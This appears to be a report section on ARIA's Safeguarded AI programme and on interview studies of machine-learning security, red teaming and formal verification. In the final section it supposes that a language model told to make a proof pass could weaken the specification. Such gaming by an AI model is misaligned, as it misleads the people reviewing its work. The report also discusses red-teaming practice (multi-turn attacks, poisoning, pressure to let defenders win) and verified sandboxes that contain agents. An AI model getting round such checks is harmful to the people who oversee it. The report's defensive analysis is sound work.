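The cybersecurity call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. Three to six "blue teams" will use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and an independent red team will attack it. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six for building, one for the attack and one for review. The HACMS attackers had six weeks, but ARIA's red team can watch the software being built. Blue teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can also look for gaps.

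ARIA justifies the call by arguing that AI can greatly reduce the work of producing proofs. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. In a recent benchmark of 12,504 specifications, language models produced code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. The models received the specifications, so the scores don't measure whether AI can help people write correct ones.

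The call also excludes some attacks, including those that trick staff, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with supplies or use information leaked through physical side effects such as timing. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks on the software itself account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of that cost in place.

The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. ARIA has since opened the call to blue teams on a rolling basis. It still says it will announce the successful applicants "in the coming months", and it lists no red-team results.

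### Verified software from an unverified AI

Software written by an AI can be verified without verifying the AI itself. For example, a language model could write a firewall and a proof that only authorised devices can connect through it. If a small checker confirms the proof, it doesn't matter whether the model was honest, careless or malicious. If the model also drafted the specification, a person has to read it closely, because checking the proof would not reveal a flaw in the specification.

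The proof covers the firewall and nothing else the model does. The same model might still give a user dangerous medical advice. As an agent with a valid password, it could also send harmful commands that the firewall would correctly let through.

Verified software can still limit what an AI is able to do. If the code that isolates an agent under test provably sends nothing to unapproved addresses, the agent can't use a bug in that code to reach them. Omohundro describes his aim as securing infrastructure against AI attacks instead of proving that an AI will behave well. When another commenter objected that an AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, he agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

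The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ammann's thesis also leaves a question about AI itself open. It assumes that AI agents can speed up verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme's proofs don't address that question because they cover the software the agents produce.

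## Obstacles reported by practitioners

ARIA expects AI to make proofs less work to produce. Practitioners agree that proofs take a lot of work, but many of the obstacles they describe have little to do with proof. Most of the studies that asked practitioners about obstacles are small, and the main one on formal proof deals mostly with conventional software.

### Why companies leave models undefended

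Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

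When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Only two chose adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that a proof of local robustness rules out. Most image problems in the neural-network verification competition therefore concern an attack that few of these organisations put first. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as a sticker on a pedestrian's coat. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because the organisations had no cars or drones.

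Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Some reported that attackers had already misled or poisoned their models, but ordinary security problems, such as poor access control, seemed to worry them more. Neither an organisation's size nor how long it had used machine learning predicted whether it had faced such attacks. People who knew more about attacks on models were more concerned about them, but only 29% of respondents reported such knowledge, while 82% knew about machine learning. Respondents who called an attack irrelevant often said their setup made it infeasible. This can be a good reason, since an outsider can't copy a model by querying it if only employees can query it.

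The most detailed explanation of why defences go unused comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had implemented a defence. Mink and colleagues identify three factors:

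- Practitioners have little reason to learn about these attacks and few usable materials to learn from.
- They can't assess how much risk their own models face.
- Their companies' structures and goals favour other work.

Participants learned what their projects, clients and courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Research papers covered the attacks, but participants found the papers hard to understand and harder to apply.

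Without this knowledge, they misjudged the risks. One participant thought that nobody could craft misleading inputs for his company's models without first breaking into its servers. But the company let customers query the models over the internet, and an attacker can often craft such inputs by sending queries and studying the answers. Another participant offered his colleagues a treat if they could break his model. This is an easy and sensible way to test how a model handles odd inputs, but people typing in whatever comes to mind are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that an attacker would use.

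Even practitioners who understood the risk often could not act on it. Data collectors and model trainers knew little about each other's work, although data poisoning affects both. Several practitioners assumed that the security team, the web developers or the company's owner would protect the model. Others expected defences to take too much time or money, and one estimated that a team with the right skills would cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, which one participant who worked on financial models considered unacceptable because errors would lose the client money.

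Many participants said they would look for a ready-made defence in the libraries and cloud platforms they already used, but none of them knew of one. Three years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had listed three libraries for testing models against attacks, so part of the problem was that the people who needed existing tools did not know about them.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about these attacks, but found no such link for a background in machine learning. This fits the earlier survey, but the new evidence is weak because only 12 professionals took part. The two correlations with a security background had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, where a p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if none exists.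 For machine learning, the values were 0.101 and 0.056, and the last of these only just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also ran six tests. If a background made no difference at all, six independent tests could still produce at least one apparent correlation with a probability of up to

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.008, and neither result for security passes it.

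The same researchers built two hacking puzzles that show how to poison a model's training data, and report that the puzzles interested students at Carnegie Mellon University in these attacks. Such exercises could make up for missing coursework, but they would not settle who is responsible for a model's security once the students have jobs.

### Red teams under pressure to lose

Employers may not want to hear about the flaws their red teams find. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who carried out, managed or studied red teaming of generative AI. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw can mean redesigning the product and delaying its launch.

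One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should be allowed to win. Another team found that it could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather-prediction system. Managers had at first enjoyed the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them to promote the product. When they understood the implications, they ordered the team to stop the attacks, although the defenders could not fix the flaw.

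Regulation sometimes narrowed the tests. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. Such a test misses dangerous answers that contain none of the listed terms. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to pursue the worst offender and believed that being the safest would make the product less pleasant to use.

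The testers also had little power inside their organisations. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to testers who spent their days reading or viewing harmful material. One participant said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to resign.

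Better tools would remove only some of these obstacles. Eleven participants had high hopes for automated testing but did not rely on the available tools, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Microsoft's red team had a similar experience with automatic scoring in specialised fields. One tester used ChatGPT to rewrite a few convincing pieces of misinformation in many ways, and said that his team then began to lead the exercises. AI helped because the small team had been short of material, but it would not have helped a team whose manager wanted it to lose.

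*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. Twenty of them treated the work as a search through all possible prompts and judged success mainly by how many attacks worked and how varied they were. The search can never be complete because there are too many prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, for example, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts just ten pieces long.

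Nineteen of the 22 participants tested single messages, although participants said that good red teaming should also cover longer conversations. Their tests would miss a user who leads a model to a harmful answer over ten messages that each look innocent. One participant with a machine learning background disliked work on rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little technically. Researchers who need publications may therefore avoid work that would help a company test its chatbot.

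### Keeping a proof valid

The best evidence on why engineers rarely use proofs for conventional software comes from *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, by Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025). They interviewed 30 people who prove that programs meet their specifications, with either a proof assistant or a tool that searches for much of the proof automatically. They left one interview out of the analysis because the person had too little experience.

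Nineteen of the remaining 29 said that this work requires a lot of expertise. Twelve counted the proving itself among the hardest parts, and 12 raised the problem of keeping proofs valid as software changes. A small example shows how that problem arises. This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    total = total + i
```

To prove that the result is n(n + 1)/2, an engineer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here it is

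total = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

When the loop ends, i equals n, and the result follows. Now a colleague tidies the code so that i starts at 1, the loop runs while i ≤ n, and each pass adds i to the total before increasing it. The program gives the same answers and passes the same tests, but the old invariant is false. With i at 1 and the total at 0, it says that 0 = 1. Someone has to replace it with

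total = i(i − 1)/2 and i ≤ n + 1.

This takes a minute in a five-line program, but in a large one, a change can invalidate many such statements. Eight participants complained that even small edits could break proofs in unexpected places. Many therefore preferred to verify code that rarely changes. They also recommended starting verification early in a project, when code changes most, and Brugger and colleagues note that the two pieces of advice conflict.

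Automation reduces the work but can make failures harder to understand. When a tool can't complete a proof, the program may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the solver may have failed to find a valid proof. Nine participants described the tools as black boxes, and ten wanted counterexamples when a proof fails. One said that a solver given too many facts could no longer prove that one plus one is two. Users then have to decide which facts to leave out, so they do part of the proof by hand. Sixteen complained about performance, and one found any wait of more than ten seconds annoying.

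Twelve participants cited finding bugs as an example of a successful project, and 22 said the software's importance was a key reason to verify it. Eleven said verification works only when the requirements are clear. A pedestrian detector does not meet this condition, though an aircraft's braking controller may.

Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so a proof about the old network no longer applies. But neural-network verifiers need no handwritten invariants, so the engineer can rerun the verifier on the new weights. This takes computing time instead of skilled labour, if the verifier can still prove or disprove the property. Handwritten proofs about the rest of the vehicle remain valid only if the new network satisfies their assumptions about it.

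### Properties that are hard to write down

Before running a verification tool, an engineer has to state the property to be checked in a language the tool can read. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the difficulties from the viewpoint of people who build such tools. It is an expert assessment, so it doesn't measure how often users run into each problem.

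Practitioners criticise VNN-LIB, the format that the verification competition uses for properties. The formula for local robustness fits on one line, but in VNN-LIB an image with only 784 pixels takes at least 2,352 statements, because each pixel needs a variable, a lower limit and an upper limit. The format as they describe it can refer to only one network at a time, so an engineer can't directly check whether a compressed network agrees with the original. It also has no formally defined meaning, so it is impossible to prove that a tool interprets it correctly.

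VNN-LIB files describe the failure that the verifier should look for, so the engineer has to negate the property by hand. To prove that the network always classifies an image as a 7, she should ask for an input on which *some* other digit scores at least as high as 7. If she mistakenly asks for one on which *every* other digit does, the verifier may correctly report that none exists. She would then believe that the network always returns 7, when it might sometimes return 1.

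Units can cause a similar mistake. A braking network might receive the distance to a pedestrian in metres divided by 60, so that its input always lies between 0 and 1. If an engineer thinking in metres writes the condition "at least 45", no input the network receives in use will meet it, so the proof would be valid but irrelevant to the car. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the quantities in a problem and the numbers a network processes.

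Newer languages remove some of these difficulties. CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, lets an engineer write one specification that covers several networks, link it to a file of images and send it to many verifiers. Another language, Vehicle, can check that the inputs have the right dimensions before verification starts and connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system, but it works with far fewer verifiers.

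Query languages need a further extension to handle probabilities, because a query that asks whether a failing input exists can't state how common each input is. It therefore can't express the fairness rule for the loan model, which depends on the distribution of incomes, so tools such as FairSquare take a separate population program. A richer language could include that program, but it still couldn't define a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the set of inputs a network will receive in use usually has no precise mathematical definition.

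### Diagnosing a wrong probability

A wrong probability of collision can come from a program that leaves out fog, inference that stopped too early, or a software bug. The user sees only the number, so she has to work out what went wrong, much like an engineer whose proof has failed.

*Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) argues that existing probabilistic programming languages trade efficiency against ease of use and the range of models they support. Stan, for example, offers efficient automatic inference but makes it harder to build a program from separately written parts. Its main inference method also needs to calculate how the probability changes as each hidden value changes. A driving simulator usually can't supply this, so an engineer who puts one inside a probabilistic program may have to use slower methods.

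Users also need statistical knowledge. *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (2022) suggests that people with little statistical training may not feel confident using these methods, even with code templates.

Users need such knowledge, for example, to choose a prior distribution, which describes what they believe before seeing the data. If a detector finds all 20 pedestrians in a test, an engineer who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely should now expect it to miss 1 in 22, or 4.5%. A colleague who began as confident as if the detector had already found 98 pedestrians without a miss should expect 1 in 120, or 0.8%. After 2,000 successes, their estimates would be almost the same, at 0.050% and 0.048%. The prior therefore matters most when data are scarce, as they usually are for rare and dangerous failures.

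A simple way to check a probabilistic program is to run it before giving it any data. If a traffic model produces cars travelling at 500 metres per second, the prior is wrong. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) collects quality checks for probabilistic models from *Statistical Rethinking*, a textbook used to train researchers in many fields. Analysts currently learn to apply these checks by hand, so software that ran them automatically could save work and run checks that people forget.

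There is little evidence about users themselves. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) includes a debugging study with only 18 participants. None of these four works is about verifying learned systems. Engineers who only draw random scenes from a program, as in most uses of Scenic, avoid many of these problems because they don't need to infer hidden values from data. They do face these problems when they want to learn from accident records how often pedestrians step into the road, or to infer the likely cause of a collision.

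### Who answered

The studies reached very different groups.

| Study | Participants | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Mostly security-sensitive fields; no startups |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | The researchers' contacts and online communities |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | A freelancing site |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals | A conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni |
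| Ren and colleagues | 17 people in or close to red teaming | Social networks and referrals in China |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 people, including 15 PhD students | Creators and users of public datasets |
| Brugger and colleagues | 30 practitioners, 21 from academia or the public sector | Professional contacts and referrals |

Interviews like these can show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Although 19 of the 29 interviewees mentioned expertise, that does not mean 66% of all engineers would.

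People also chose whether to take part in these studies. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues declined because they knew too little about the subject, had not encountered it or thought it irrelevant to their field. The survey may therefore overstate how much practitioners know. Three of the 16 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited from industry accepted, compared with 19 of the 60 others. They were least able to reach company red teams, whose work is often confidential.

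Practitioners' experience with the methods varied just as much. Seventeen of the 30 verification practitioners help to develop tools they use, so they have got past the obstacles that make others give up. Almost none of Mink and colleagues' participants had implemented a defence, so their objections about cost and lost accuracy are mostly predictions, although their complaints about missing training and unclear responsibility come from their own jobs.

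Practitioners in two unrelated fields, red teaming and verification, had trouble saying what their work was meant to protect. Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were protecting and got vague and inconsistent answers. A verification practitioner said the bottleneck was working out what the user intended and expressing it in a formal language.

### What better tools could change

The obstacles fall into three groups according to what might remove them.

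| What would have to change | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Tools | Slow and opaque provers, proofs that break after harmless edits, specifications thousands of lines long, inference that users have to check by hand |
| Incentives and organisation | Nobody responsible for a model's security, tests that start just before release, managers who want the defenders to win |
| The problem itself | No definition of a pedestrian or a harmful answer, more possible prompts than anyone could try |

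Some obstacles belong to more than one group. Lack of expertise is partly due to poor tools, but it also depends on whether companies pay for training. The loss of accuracy caused by defences may shrink as researchers find better ones, although nobody has shown that it will disappear.

Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on models, and MITRE's ATLAS now provides one. In 2025, eight of Brugger and colleagues' participants hoped AI would help write specifications and proofs. The benchmark results that ARIA cited in 2026 support the hope about proofs, with success rates from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny.

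These success rates don't show how much work AI saves, because the tasks it fails are probably the hardest. If each of the 18% of Dafny tasks that the models failed took an engineer ten times as long as each of the others, those tasks would account for

(18 × 10) / (18 × 10 + 82) ≈ 69%

of the work, and the models would save less than a third of it. The speed with which Claude Code wrote the drone proofs for Vin and colleagues is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the saving either, because the proofs they wrote by hand were about a different system. A fair test would give engineers the same tasks with and without AI and count the hours, including the time spent on failed attempts.

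AI could also help maintain proofs when code changes. When someone tidies a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, a language model can propose new invariants until the proof checker accepts one. But a model instructed to make the proof pass could weaken the specification, for example from "the total is n(n + 1)/2" to "the total is not negative". The checker would accept that proof, so a person still has to review every change to the specification.

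Making proofs easier to produce would help less with the other two groups of obstacles. ARIA's focus on verified security software avoids some of the problems of definition, because engineers can state exactly which devices a firewall should admit. A company would still have to make someone responsible for using the software and allow time to fix what its red team finds.
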